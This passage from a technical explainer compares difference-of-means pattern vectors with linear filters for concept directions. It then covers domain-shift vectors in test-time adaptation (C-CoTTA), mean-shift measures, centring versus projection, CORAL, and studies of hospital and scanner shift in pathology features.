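| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 46% | 75% | 75% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 55% | 67% | 72% |
| Vision transformer | Brightness | 38% | 62% | 61% |
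| Vision transformer | Timestamp | 67% | 72% | 73% |

The pattern vector did better than the best filter in six of the eight comparisons, tied in one and did slightly worse in one. Its lead was statistically significant in four. Picking the best filter after seeing the results favors the filters, because no single kind was best throughout. But most of the margins are small, and the only large one is for VGG16 with the timestamp, where the share of the network's decision that Pahde and colleagues could trace back to the timestamp's pixels fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern vector, and only to 54% with the best filter.

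Real artefacts gave weaker results. Some of the skin photographs contain a plaster (band-aid), a ruler or pen marks, which Pahde and colleagues cut out and pasted onto clean test images. With the plaster, VGG16 rose from 75% to 79% using the pattern vector and to 78% using the best filter. The other three networks changed by at most one percentage point with any of the vectors, partly because the plaster had done them little harm. In the earlier preprint, which also tests the other two artefacts, VGG16 rose with the ruler from 72% to 79% using the pattern vector and to 77% using the best filter, but with the pen marks it stayed at 75% in every case.

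In that version, the pattern vector performed clearly worse in two cases. On the brightened X-rays, ResNet-18 reached 67% with the pattern vector and 74% with logistic regression. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may have been correlated with the direction of the artefact. On the plaster, EfficientNet-B0 dropped from 82% to 79% with the pattern vector and stayed at 82% with every filter. With the pattern vector, its accuracy on clean images also fell, from 87% to 84%.

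The main results of 2025 use ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18, and EfficientNet-B0 scores 83% on the plaster with every vector. On the brightened X-rays, the best filter raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy from 46% to 50% in the earlier version and from 46% to 75% in the later one. The earlier experiments corrected only the network's last convolutional layer, while the later ones corrected one of the last three, which may explain part of the difference. Because the results vary this much with the set-up, they can't support a general ranking of the vectors.

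Pahde and colleagues advise using a filter instead of the pattern vector to decide whether an image contains a concept, because filters are built for that task. Their example is a concept bottleneck model, which scores each image on a list of concepts and feeds those scores to a second linear classifier. The second classifier can compensate for a tilted direction, but it needs the concepts to be well separated.

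### What a difference of means absorbs

The noise in the simulations had the same average in both groups, so subtracting the means cancelled it. The main objection to the pattern vector is that anything whose average differs between the groups does not cancel. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that if an artefact is more common in one class than another, the difference of means mixes the artefact with the features that really define the class.

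One of their test sets contains smiling and unsmiling faces, with a watermark that is usually bolder on the smiling ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one feature is 1 for a bold watermark and 0 for a faint one, and a second is 1 for a smile and 0 for no smile. Half the faces are smiling, and the watermark is bold on 90% of those and 10% of the others. The direction of the watermark is (1, 0). But 90% of the faces with a bold watermark are smiling, against 10% of those with a faint one, so subtracting the mean of the faint group from the mean of the bold group gives (1, 0.8).

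This vector is about 39 degrees off, the same error the filter had in the earlier example. Here the filter is correct, because the first feature predicts the watermark perfectly and the smile gets no weight. But the smile does get some weight when the features are noisy. If independent noise with a variance of 0.01 affects both features, the filter becomes (1, 0.08), and with a variance of 0.09 it becomes (1, 0.4). The noisier the watermark feature is, the more the smile helps to predict the watermark.

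Delzer and Bender address this by computing the vector within a single class. Among smiling faces, the second feature is always 1 and the difference of means is (1, 0). They think filters usually need the same restriction. The restriction requires class labels and a class that contains images both with and without the artefact. It doesn't help with anything else that accompanies the artefact within that class. Using domain labels instead of concept labels carries the same risk, as with the two hospitals in the previous section.

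Delzer and Bender warn that a correction based on a contaminated vector may suppress information the model needs. They still prefer pattern vectors when the features are noisy, citing experiments by Pahde and colleagues. In their own comparison, with little data and very strong false correlations, the most consistent correction method used no concept vector. It added training images in which the artefact was altered and the correct label kept.

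### How far apart the two directions are in practice

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the methods on a larger scale. Their FastCAV subtracts the mean of all the images, concept and random together, from the mean of the concept images. The overall mean lies on the line between the two group means, so the result points in the same direction as the pattern vector. They tested it on 48 visual concepts in eight networks, with 60 concept images and 60 random images at a time.

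In the seven networks where the SVM finished within four days, the average cosine between the SVM and FastCAV vectors was between 0.81 and 0.90, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. The two methods recognised concepts about equally well, with FastCAV slightly more accurate in six of the networks and slightly less accurate in the seventh. FastCAV was also 46 times faster on average.

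The rule that filters separate groups better assumes that the within-group covariance is known, so this result does not contradict it. Here the covariance had to be estimated from 120 images, in layers with hundreds of thousands of features. Fisher's discriminant, which uses this estimate, did worse than the difference of means in seven of the eight networks. In ResNet-50 it recognised concepts with 72% accuracy, compared with 89% for FastCAV.

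The shortage of images also helps explain why the SVM ends up near the difference of means. Its vector is a weighted sum of the images that determine the boundary, with positive weights for concept images and negative weights for random ones. In a space with so many dimensions, most of the images help determine the boundary. Between 52% and 88% of the concept images did so, as did between 79% and almost 100% of the random ones. If every image had the same weight, the sum would point in the same direction as the difference of means.

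The two methods sometimes differ widely in accuracy on individual concepts, which the averages don't show. In one layer of a vision transformer, the SVM recognised a concept with 95% accuracy and FastCAV with 55%, which is little better than guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues think that in such cases the two means lie close together compared with the spread of the images. The accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8% of the vectors, and FastCAV was more accurate in nearly two thirds of these.

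The choice of random images mattered more than the choice of method. SVM vectors trained for the same concept against different random images had an average cosine of only 0.22 to 0.45 with one another, compared with 0.60 to 0.83 for FastCAV vectors. FastCAV is more stable partly because the mean of the concept images stays the same in every run, and a stable vector can still be wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues had no known directions to compare with, so their results measure agreement and accuracy, not whether either vector captures only the concept.

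The two directions can also be close in language models. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, looked for directions that represent honesty and compassion. For honesty, they wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake and a user asks about it. They paired each scenario with two sets of instructions, identical except for a final request to be truthful or evasive. They then averaged the features over each response and trained a logistic regression to tell truthful responses from evasive ones. For both traits, and in every layer, the regression's direction was close to the difference of means. Matching the instructions in this way also leaves fewer accidental differences for either method to pick up.

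Herbster and colleagues use the filter's boundary to decide whether the features at a given word need changing, and its direction to decide where to move them. Their simplest method moves the features at every word, and its standard step is as long as the gap between the two group means measured along the filter. If the filter and the difference of means were as far apart in direction as in the worked example, that step would be (1.22, −0.98) instead of (2, 0), so it would change the second feature even though its average is the same in both groups. This error gets smaller as the filter's direction gets closer to the difference of means.

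## How is a distribution shift written as a vector?

A pattern vector needs only features and a label that is 0 or 1, and the label can mark anything. *Controllable Continual Test-Time Adaptation* uses it to mark the domain. Its method, C-CoTTA, sets y = 1 for images from the target domain and y = 0 for images from the source domain, and regresses the features on y:

v = cov(g(x), y) / var(y)

As derived in the previous section, v is the mean of the target features minus the mean of the source features. Adding noise moved the cockatoos' mean from (4, 2) to (3, 4), so their v is (−1, 2).

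Every image that arrives after deployment comes from the target domain, so nobody has to annotate images to assign y. The paper calls y a "pseudo-label", which usually means a class label predicted by the model, but the formula doesn't use predictions. The method needs them only to sort the target images into classes.

C-CoTTA adapts a model to a target domain that keeps changing, for example from noise to blur to snow. It computes a new v for every batch of images and always measures from the source domain. The vector therefore describes how the current images differ from the training data, not from the previous batch.

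The paper's text describes subtracting the target from the source, but its formulas subtract the source from the target, which gives a vector pointing from source to target. Reversing the order would flip the sign of every sensitivity.

### Three vectors

Let P be the prototype of the source domain and P_c the prototype of its class c. Let Q and Q_c be the same for the target domain. C-CoTTA uses three kinds of vector:

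- Domain-level shift vector: v = Q − P
- Class-level shift vector: v_c = Q_c − P_c
- Class-to-class vector, from class i to class j: u_ij = P_j − P_i

| Vector | From the source | From the target | Predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-level | All class prototypes | Every image in the batch | None |
| Class-level | One class prototype | Images that the model confidently assigns to the class | Needed for Q_c |
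| Class-to-class | Two class prototypes | Nothing | None |

The method needs the source class prototypes in advance but no source images afterwards. It computes the class-to-class vectors once, before adaptation starts.

In the bird example, the prototype of the clean cockatoos is at (4, 2) and that of the clean egrets is at (2, 4). The class-to-class vector from cockatoo to egret is (−2, 2), and the class-level shift vector of the cockatoos is (−1, 2). The cosine between them is 0.95, so the noise pushes the cockatoos almost straight towards the egrets. C-CoTTA compares the two kinds of vector for every pair of classes to discourage such movement.

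### Predicted labels and the entropy filter

Wrong predicted labels can badly distort a class-level vector. The three noisy cockatoos have the features (1, 4), (5, 3) and (3, 5), and the classifier labels only the second one "cockatoo". A target prototype built from predicted labels would therefore be (5, 3), and the class-level shift vector would be (1, 1) instead of (−1, 2). Because (1, 1) is at right angles to (−2, 2), the shift would appear to include no movement towards the egrets.

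Adding more images would not fix this, because the errors are not random. The images that move furthest towards another class get that class's label, so their own class's average leaves them out. *Controllable Continual Test-Time Adaptation* lists contaminated prototypes among its limitations and warns that they can make the control of the shift ineffective or even wrong.

To reduce the contamination, the method leaves uncertain images out of the class prototypes. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the model's predicted class probabilities p₁, …, p_C, where C is the number of classes:

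H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_C ln p_C)

The entropy is 0 if the model gives one class a probability of 1, and reaches its maximum, ln C, if all C classes are equally likely. C-CoTTA drops images whose entropy is above 0.4 ln C, or 40% of the maximum.

With ten classes, the threshold is 0.92. If the model gives one class 85% and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, the entropy is 0.75 and the filter keeps the image. At 80%, the entropy is 0.94 and the filter removes it. If the model gives two classes 50% each, the entropy is only 0.69, so the filter keeps that image too. The filter therefore removes images whose predictions are spread over many classes, but it can keep a tie between two, where a wrong label is most likely. With 1,000 classes, the threshold is 2.76, and the filter keeps even an image tied between 15 classes.

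The filter comes from *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022), where Niu, Wu and colleagues used it to choose which images a model should learn from during use. In a preliminary experiment, they sorted ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise of medium severity by entropy and adapted a ResNet-50 on different fractions of them. Images with low entropy helped most, and those with very high entropy could make the model worse. Among the images that pass the filter, their method also gives more weight to those with lower entropy.

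This experiment supports using the filter to choose training examples. But the images in a class prototype should be typical of their class in the target domain, and the images that the model still recognises with confidence may be those the corruption changed least. If so, the filtered prototype lies too close to the source and the class-level vector is too short.

C-CoTTA tested the threshold on CIFAR-10-C and found that the part of the method that uses class-level vectors worked less well when the value was much higher or much lower. The paper suggests that a loose filter admits too many misclassified images, while a strict one leaves too few images to represent the class.

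An entropy threshold can't catch confident mistakes, because confident predictions have low entropy. Suppose the bird classifier turns its two scores into probabilities with a softmax. The higher-scoring class then gets 88% for the noisy cockatoos at (5, 3) and (3, 5), and 95% for the one at (1, 4). The entropies are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.19, and the threshold for two classes is 0.28. The filter therefore discards the first two predictions, including the only correct one, and keeps the third, which misclassifies a cockatoo as an egret.

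### What class proportions add to the vector

The domain-level vector avoids these errors because it averages all the images in the batch, whatever their predicted labels, but it also changes when the mix of classes changes.

Let π_c be the share of class c in the source data and ρ_c its share in the target data. The domain prototypes are then weighted averages of the class prototypes:

P = Σ π_c P_c and Q = Σ ρ_c Q_c

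Adding and subtracting Σ ρ_c P_c splits their difference in two:

Q − P = Σ ρ_c (Q_c − P_c) + Σ (ρ_c − π_c) P_c

The first sum is the within-class part, which averages the class-level shift vectors. The second is the proportion part, which is zero if the class proportions don't change.

Suppose a domain has two classes with source prototypes (0, 0) and (4, 0), each making up half of the data. In the target domain, both classes move by (0, 1), and the first class grows to 80% of the data. The source domain's prototype is (2, 0), and the target domain's is 0.8 × (0, 1) + 0.2 × (4, 1) = (0.8, 1). The domain-level vector is therefore (−1.2, 1), although each class moved by (0, 1).

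The within-class part is (0, 1) and the proportion part is 0.3 × (0, 0) − 0.3 × (4, 0) = (−1.2, 0). The change in proportions turns the vector by 50 degrees and makes it 56% longer.

This error is especially troublesome because it lies in a direction that a good classifier has to respond to in order to tell the classes apart. The changes in the shares always add up to zero, so the proportion part is always a combination of vectors from one class to another. In the example, it is 0.3 times the vector from the second class to the first.

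Suppose the first class's lead over the second falls by 1 whenever the first feature rises by 1, and doesn't depend on the second feature. The real shift, (0, 1), then has no effect on the classifier's decisions, but the classifier's sensitivity along the computed vector is 1.2. Training the model to be less sensitive along this vector would weaken its ability to separate the classes without making it more robust to the real shift.

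The split is not unique if the classes move differently. One can instead weight the class-level vectors by the source shares and multiply the changes in share by the target prototypes. If the first class moves by (0, 1) and the second by (0, 3), the domain-level vector is (−1.2, 1.4) either way, but its within-class part is (0, 1.4) with the target shares and (0, 2) with the source shares. Comparing two domains therefore requires a fixed choice of weights.

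C-CoTTA builds P from the class prototypes but Q from whatever images the batch contains. If P is the plain average of the prototypes, every class counts equally in it, however common the class was in training. The vector can then be nonzero even when no features have moved. In that case, if 80% of both the source and the target images belong to the class at (0, 0), P is still (2, 0) while Q is (0.8, 0), so the vector is (−1.2, 0).

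CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C contain equal numbers of images per class, so this problem doesn't show up over a whole dataset, but it can within a batch. A batch of 64 ImageNet photographs can include at most 64 of the 1,000 classes. Outside benchmarks, the overall class proportions often change too. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* gives medical screening and fraud detection as examples.

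Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections*, measured how much a change in proportions harms a related method of their own, TALOR. It corrects features by subtracting a running average of the target features, along with a second term that varies from image to image. They acknowledge that the average mixes the domain shift with the class composition of the incoming images. On corrupted ImageNet photographs mixed with images of unknown classes, subtracting the average alone raised accuracy on the known classes from 49.8% to 54.8%.

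They then gave the network 5,000 clean photographs with uneven class proportions, so that any correction was a mistake. The full method lowered accuracy by 0.16 percentage points when the most common class was 10 times as frequent as the rarest, and by 0.46 points when it was 100 times as frequent.

The loss is small, but the test is milder than the ratio of 100 suggests. With 1,000 classes and shares that decline gradually, even the most common class makes up less than 0.5% of the images. In a clinic that distinguishes two diagnoses, the share of one could easily go from 50% to 80%. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a contaminated vector is used to guide training, because TALOR only subtracts from the features.

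If the class labels are known, reweighting removes the proportion part. In the two-class example, counting each image of the first class 0.625 times and each image of the second 2.5 times restores equal shares, and the vector becomes (0, 1). *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining* (Yang, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights when comparing a predictor's errors in two domains, so that a difference in class proportions alone can't produce a gap. It leaves out classes with fewer than 20 images in either domain.

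Without labels, one could take the plain average of C-CoTTA's class-level vectors, which would give the same result if the predicted labels were correct. But averaging them would bring back the labelling errors that the domain-level vector avoids, and classes missing from the batch would have no vector to include. Which version is better depends on whether the model's predictions or the class proportions are more reliable. *Maintaining Consistent Inter-Class Topology in Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) takes a related approach, using weights to account for class imbalance within each batch when it adjusts the distances between class centres.

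### How the shift vector differs from a CAV

C-CoTTA presents its vector as a concept activation vector, but Kim and colleagues' procedure differs from it in several ways:

| | CAV in TCAV | Domain-level vector in C-CoTTA |
|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | Images that show a chosen concept | The current batch |
| Negative examples | Random images, or another concept | Source data, in the form of stored prototypes |
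| Source of the labels | A person | The time of arrival |
| Method | Usually a linear classifier | Difference of means |
| Feature extractor | Fixed | Changes during adaptation |
| Significance test | Repeated runs with new random images | None |

The changing feature extractor has no counterpart in TCAV, which explains a finished network. C-CoTTA updates all the trainable weights. The target features therefore come from the network as it is now, while the stored source prototypes come from the network as it was before adaptation. Let g₀ be the original feature extractor and g₁ the current one. The computed vector is then the sum of two differences:

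Q − P = [mean of g₁(target) − mean of g₁(source)] + [mean of g₁(source) − mean of g₀(source)]

The first bracket is the distance between the domains in the current network. The second is how far the source features have moved because the weights changed. If the updates add (0.5, 0) to the features of every image, a batch of clean source images will seem to have shifted by (0.5, 0). Measuring this error would require the source images, which the method doesn't have.

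The error is zero before the first update and can build up afterwards, so a longer vector late in a run is weak evidence that the data have moved further from the source. Freezing the feature extractor, as TCAV does, would remove the error but also rule out this kind of adaptation.

C-CoTTA omits the significance test, so it uses whatever vector a batch produces, even though two batches from the same domain would also have slightly different means. A bad vector in TCAV leads to a misleading explanation but leaves the network unchanged, while in C-CoTTA it enters the training objective and changes the network.

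### The displacement as a measure of size

Other recent work uses the same difference of means mainly for its length. The raw length is hard to interpret, because multiplying all the features by ten makes the vector ten times as long without changing anything important. Yang, Pradhan and colleagues therefore divide it by the spread of the source features:

normalised mean shift = ‖Q − P‖ / √(tr Σ_P)

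The double bars stand for length, and tr Σ_P is the sum of the variances of the source features. Its square root is roughly the typical distance between a source image and the source mean. For the clean cockatoos at (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 3), each feature has a variance of 1 when dividing by n − 1, as the paper does. The variances sum to 2, and the square root is about 1.41. The movement (−1, 2) has length 2.24, so the normalised shift is 2.24 / 1.41, or about 1.6.

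They study privacy auditing, which tests whether a model's behaviour reveals which examples it was trained on. If the examples it was not trained on come from a different domain, the model may treat them differently for that reason alone, and the audit will overstate how much the model reveals. They measured the shift with a separate, fixed network. The measured shift grew steadily with the severity of a brightness corruption on CIFAR-10 and was largest between photographs and paintings of the same kinds of object.

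A shift can be large in one important direction even when the normalised shift is small. Suppose a network has 768 uncorrelated features, each with a variance of 1, and the mean of one feature rises by 3. That feature has moved by three standard deviations, but the normalised shift is only 3 / √768, or about 0.11, because it is divided by the total spread of all 768 features.

For the audit itself, Yang, Pradhan and colleagues use a measure that avoids this. They first whiten the feature space, rescaling it by the inverse square root of a covariance matrix Σ so that every direction has a variance of about 1. In the example, the distance would then be 3. They also rank individual images by their position along the whitened difference of means. Up to sign, this is the same as taking the dot product of the original features with the filter vector Σ⁻¹(Q − P).

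They use the whitened distance to predict how much an audit will overestimate the leak. The predicted error was at least as large as the actual error in each of their main comparisons, as they intended. They caution that a single distance may not be enough for severe or complex shifts.

*E-BATS* (2025) measures shifts in speech recognition with a standard distance that adds a term for the difference in means to one for the difference in covariances. The two terms were 0.031 and 0.004 for Gaussian noise, and 0.004 and 0.002 for differences in speaking style. The difference in means therefore made up most of the distance in both cases, about nine tenths for noise and two thirds for speaking style.

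Alvandi and Rezaei (2025) also use this displacement in a theoretical paper, *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, about networks that learn features without labels by placing similar images close together and dissimilar ones far apart. They define a shift vector for each class, δ_c = P_c − Q_c, which has the opposite sign to C-CoTTA's. They ask how well these features support a simple classifier whose weight vector for each class is that class's mean in the new domain.

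For an image x and two classes a and b, the effect of the shift depends on

g(x) · (δ_a − δ_b)

If no feature vector is longer than R and no shift vector is longer than ε, this number is at most 2Rε in size. If the loss also changes by at most L per unit of score, the shift can add at most 2LRε to the loss. The printed theorem subtracts this term, which would mean larger shifts improve the guarantee, but the derivation and Alvandi and Rezaei's discussion both support treating it as a penalty.

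The penalty depends only on the difference between two class-level vectors, δ_a − δ_b. If all classes move by the same vector, this difference is zero and the penalty disappears, because adding one vector to every class's weights changes all of an image's scores by the same amount. The simpler limit 2LRε doesn't include this cancellation and uses the full length of the movement. The penalty covers only this change in the weights, so the decision can still change if the image's features also move.

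Alvandi and Rezaei tested whether the average length of the class-level vectors predicts accuracy. Each class counts once, so class proportions do not affect this average. As the average length increased across the corruptions and severities of CIFAR-10-C, accuracy fell by a roughly corresponding amount. The relationship held when they replaced the source classes with ten clusters that an algorithm found in unlabelled clean images.

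The results are less consistent on PACS, a collection of images in four styles and seven classes. The table shows the accuracy of features learned without labels, with each class mean estimated from five labelled images.

| Style | Average shift | Two-class tasks | Seven-class task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 3.43 | 77.2% | 30.8% |
| Art painting | 4.65 | 74.9% | 23.6% |
| Cartoon | 5.50 | 71.7% | 36.7% |
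| Sketch | 7.72 | 65.4% | 26.1% |

Accuracy on two-class tasks falls as the shift grows. On the seven-class task, accuracy is higher on cartoons than on photographs even though the shift for cartoons is 60% longer, so with only four domains, the length of the shift does not reliably rank them by difficulty.

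## What does a single shift vector leave out?

A shift vector is the difference between two means, so it is zero whenever the features change but their mean does not. When the features of different images move in different ways, the vector is only the average of those movements.

### Three constructed failures

The first example uses the bird classifier from earlier sections, in which a cockatoo's lead over an egret is the first feature minus the second. The source prototypes are (4, 2) for cockatoos and (2, 4) for egrets, so with equal numbers of both birds, the domain's prototype is (3, 3). In the target domain, the cockatoos move by (−1.5, 1.5) to (2.5, 3.5) and the egrets move by (1.5, −1.5) to (3.5, 2.5). The domain's prototype is still (3, 3), so the domain-level shift vector is zero. But the cockatoo's lead is now −1 at the cockatoo prototype and +1 at the egret prototype. If the images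 lie close to their prototypes, the classifier gets nearly all of them wrong.

Class-level vectors would reveal this movement if the true labels were known. With predicted labels, the images predicted to be cockatoos are actually the egrets at (3.5, 2.5), so the cockatoo class seems to have moved by only (−0.5, 0.5), a third of the real distance.

If the two classes swapped places exactly, the target features as a whole would have the same distribution as the source features, and no statistic of unlabelled features could detect the change. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case of this kind, a feature that is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. The feature alone gives no information about either coin, but the feature and one coin together determine the other. In the class swap, the two coins are the class and the domain.

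In the second example, the means stay the same and the covariance changes. The two classes are equally common. They are the groups from the filter-vector example, normally distributed with means (0, 0) and (2, 0), variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. The filter, (1, −0.8), misclassifies about 5% of their points.

If the covariance in the target domain is −0.8, subtracting the second feature adds noise. The variance of the score within each class rises from 0.36 to 1 + 1.28 + 0.64 = 2.92, and the error rate rises to 28%. The domain-level vector and both class-level vectors are zero. The classes are as easy to separate as before, since the weights (1, 0.8) would give a 5% error rate, but the classifier has the wrong weights for the new domain.

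In the third example, half of the bird photographs in the target domain are noisy and have moved by (−1, 2), while the other half are overexposed and have moved by (3, 0). The average movement is (1, 1), which has no effect on the cockatoo's lead. But noise lowers the lead by 3 and overexposure raises it by 3, so the classifier mislabels the noisy cockatoos and the overexposed egrets, which together are half of the images. Subtracting (1, 1) from every image's features corrects none of these errors.

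Subtracting the average movement can also increase the error rate. Suppose half of the photographs are unchanged and the rest have moved by (−2.5, 2.5). The classifier then mislabels only the cockatoos that moved, which are 25% of the photographs. Subtracting the average movement, (−1.25, 1.25), is not enough to correct them, and it pushes the unchanged egrets across the boundary, which doubles the error rate to 50%.

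### The vector as a distance between distributions

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a common measure of the distance between two distributions. It compares the average similarity of points from the same distribution with that of points from different ones. A function k, called the kernel, defines similarity. If a and a′ are independent source features, and b and b′ are independent target features, then

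MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

where E stands for the average. The linear kernel is the dot product. The average dot product of two independent vectors is the dot product of their means, so with the source mean P and the target mean Q,

MMD² = P · P + Q · Q − 2P · Q = ‖Q − P‖²

The squared length of the shift vector is therefore the squared MMD with a linear kernel. For the clean and noisy cockatoos at (4, 2) and (3, 4), the squared MMD is 20 + 25 − 40 = 5, which is the squared length of the shift vector (−1, 2).

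The linear MMD is zero in the first two examples. With a Gaussian kernel, which makes similarity fall off with distance, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It would detect the change in covariance but would not give a vector to subtract.

If the shift vector is zero, the groups have the same mean. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess at identifying a group, under any convex loss, if and only if the means are equal. Equal means are sufficient because, with a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss is at least what it would be if every point were replaced by its group's mean. When the means are equal, those replaced points all get the same prediction, so the predictor does no better than a constant guess. This limit does not apply to nonlinear classifiers, which could identify the domain in the second example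 from whether the two features tend to rise together.

### Matching covariances

After the means, the next thing to match is the covariance. *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2015) introduced a method for this called CORAL, short for correlation alignment. It first whitens the source features and then gives them the covariance of the target features. For a centred source feature vector a, the result is

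a′ = Σ_T^(1/2) Σ_S^(−1/2) a

where Σ_S and Σ_T are the two covariance matrices. A new classifier then learns from the transformed source features and their labels. Another option is to whiten each domain separately. Standardisation, or z-scoring, is simpler: it divides each centred feature by its standard deviation, but leaves the correlations alone. It would not help in the second example, where only a correlation changed.

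CORAL only partly helps there. The overall covariance, including the gap between the classes, is [[2, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] in the source and [[2, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] in the target. A linear discriminant trained on the CORAL features has weights proportional to (1, −0.20) and a 20% error rate on the target, which is better than 28% but much worse than the achievable 5%. This happens because many transformations match the two covariances. Flipping the sign of the second feature also matches them exactly and would bring the error rate back to 5%, but the covariances alone don't show that it is the better choice.

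Covariances also take much more data to estimate than means. With 768 features, a mean has 768 entries and a covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct ones. A sample of n images varies in at most n − 1 directions. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) mentions a source set of 795 examples with 4,096 features each, which leaves at least 3,302 directions with no observed variation. The usual remedy, as in ridge regression, is to add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal, and the estimated variance in those directions then depends only on that constant.

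### Centring and projection

There are two ways to remove a shift vector v, and they are easy to confuse. Centring subtracts v from the target features only. (Subtracting each domain's own mean from its features has the same effect on the gap between domains.) Projection removes the component along v from all features, source and target alike:

- Centring: b → b − v
- Projection: x → x − (x · v / v · v) v

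Suppose both kinds of bird move by (−2, 2), which takes the cockatoos from (4, 2) to (2, 4) and the egrets from (2, 4) to (0, 6). Centring puts both classes back where they were. Projection sends all four prototypes to (3, 3), which removes the difference between the birds, because they differed only along the direction of the shift. If the shift had been (1, 1) instead, projection would have preserved the whole difference, putting the cockatoos at (1, −1) and the egrets at (−1, 1) in both domains.

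Centring also removes any real difference between the domains' averages. Suppose healthy patients have the mean (0, 0), sick patients have the mean (4, 0), and the classifier's boundary is at 2 on the first feature, which has a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Half of the training patients are sick. At a specialist clinic 80% are sick, but the images of each group look the same as before. The shift vector is (1.2, 0), only because the class proportions differ. Centring moves the sick patients' mean to 2.8, and the classifier then misses 21% of them instead of 2%. Projection would delete the first feature, which the classifier needs for the diagnosis.

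He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If class proportions differ between two groups, a transformation can equalise both the groups' overall means and their means within each class only if it also makes the class means equal. In the clinic, the sick patients initially had the same mean as in training, but centring shifted it to make the overall means equal.

Centring requires knowing which domain each image comes from. Projection does not, because it applies the same map to every image, but it usually requires a new classifier that does not rely on the removed component.

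Projection makes the domain means equal, and so hides the domain from a linear classifier, only if it removes the right direction. *Null It Out* (2020) projects out the weights of a linear classifier, which form a filter vector. It notes that a new classifier can often still recover the attribute, so it repeats the step many times. The theorem in *LEACE* explains why one step may not be enough, since projecting out the filter can leave the means unequal. For example, if the means differ by (2, 0) and the filter is (1, −0.8), the means still differ by (0.78, 0.98) after the projection. Projecting out the difference of means makes them equal in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared this single step with 35 rounds of the iterative method for removing gender. Both hid gender about equally well, but the single step disturbed the rest of the space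 less.

### Evidence from hospitals and scanners

Medical images are the best real test, because hospitals differ in their stains, scanners and patients. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten networks that turn images of tissue into features. All ten strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from, and a logistic regression on the features of one network identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy.

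Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, collected 5,036 stomach-tissue slides from five Korean hospitals. Their models classified each slide as malignant or normal, with each hospital held out in turn for testing. In both training and testing, they subtracted each hospital's mean feature vector from the features of its images. They measured the remaining hospital signal with a classifier that assigns a slide to the most common hospital among its 15 nearest neighbours. Always guessing the largest hospital would be right 52% of the time.

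| Correction | Hospital classifier's accuracy | AUC for malignancy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 0.8204 |
| Centring | 0.709 | 0.8274 |
| CORAL | 0.587 | 0.8144 |
| Whitening each hospital | 0.570 | 0.8248 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant slide gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Centring also reduced the linear MMD between hospitals from 35.96 to 0.54. In principle it should have reached zero, but it probably didn't because the subtracted mean gives more weight to slides with more tissue.

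Centring thus removed nearly all of the difference in means and about half of the hospital classifier's advantage over guessing. Matching covariances removed much of the remaining advantage but did not improve diagnosis more than centring did. The diagnostic gain from centring is uncertain because it was not statistically significant (P = 0.10) and repeated runs of a single configuration differed by about as much.

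Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, ran a similar test on 25,853 small images of lymph nodes from four hospitals. They standardised each feature within each hospital and trained a logistic regression to detect tumours. Before standardisation, the same kind of classifier could identify the hospital with an AUC of 0.978 to 0.999. Afterwards it did no better than one with no features at all. The AUC for tumours at unseen hospitals did not improve:

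| Network | No correction | Standardised by hospital |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.877 | 0.872 |
| Phikon | 0.977 | 0.929 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.957 | 0.925 |

The two studies used different detectors, which can explain why the hospital signal vanished in one and partly survived in the other. Standardisation makes the means equal, so a linear classifier has to fail, even if other differences remain. A nearest-neighbour classifier can still use the shape of each hospital's feature distribution. After Pritha and colleagues standardised the features of their liver scans within each of three scanners, a random forest, which is a nonlinear classifier, still identified the scanner with an AUC of 1.000.

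The results for diagnosis are compatible too. A network can encode the hospital in directions that hardly affect the diagnosis, so removing them brings little benefit. Phikon already reached 0.977 without any correction. Standardisation can also remove useful information if the share of tumour images differs between hospitals, as in the clinic example.

An offset mostly harms decisions made at a fixed threshold, which AUC does not measure. Subtracting one vector from the features of all of a hospital's images changes every score of a linear classifier by the same amount, so the ranking of the images and the AUC within that hospital stay the same. The falls in AUC that Pritha and colleagues found must therefore come from rescaling the features or from training on standardised data, not from subtracting the unseen hospital's mean.

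This also weakens a practical claim in the stomach study. Vanchhay and colleagues report that ten unlabelled slides are enough to set up the method at a new hospital, since using more changed the average AUC by less than 0.001. But replacing the new hospital's mean with the average of the training hospitals' means lowered the average AUC by only 0.0019. Because the AUC barely depended on the new hospital's mean, the test can't show that ten slides estimate that mean well.

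Rescanning the same slides gives a cleaner measurement, because the tissue and patients stay the same. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, used 480 regions from 48 slides, each scanned on five machines. They measured the distance between a region's features on one scanner and on a reference scanner, using only slides held out from fitting the correction.

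| Correction | Prost40M | DistillPath |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.65 | 17.55 |
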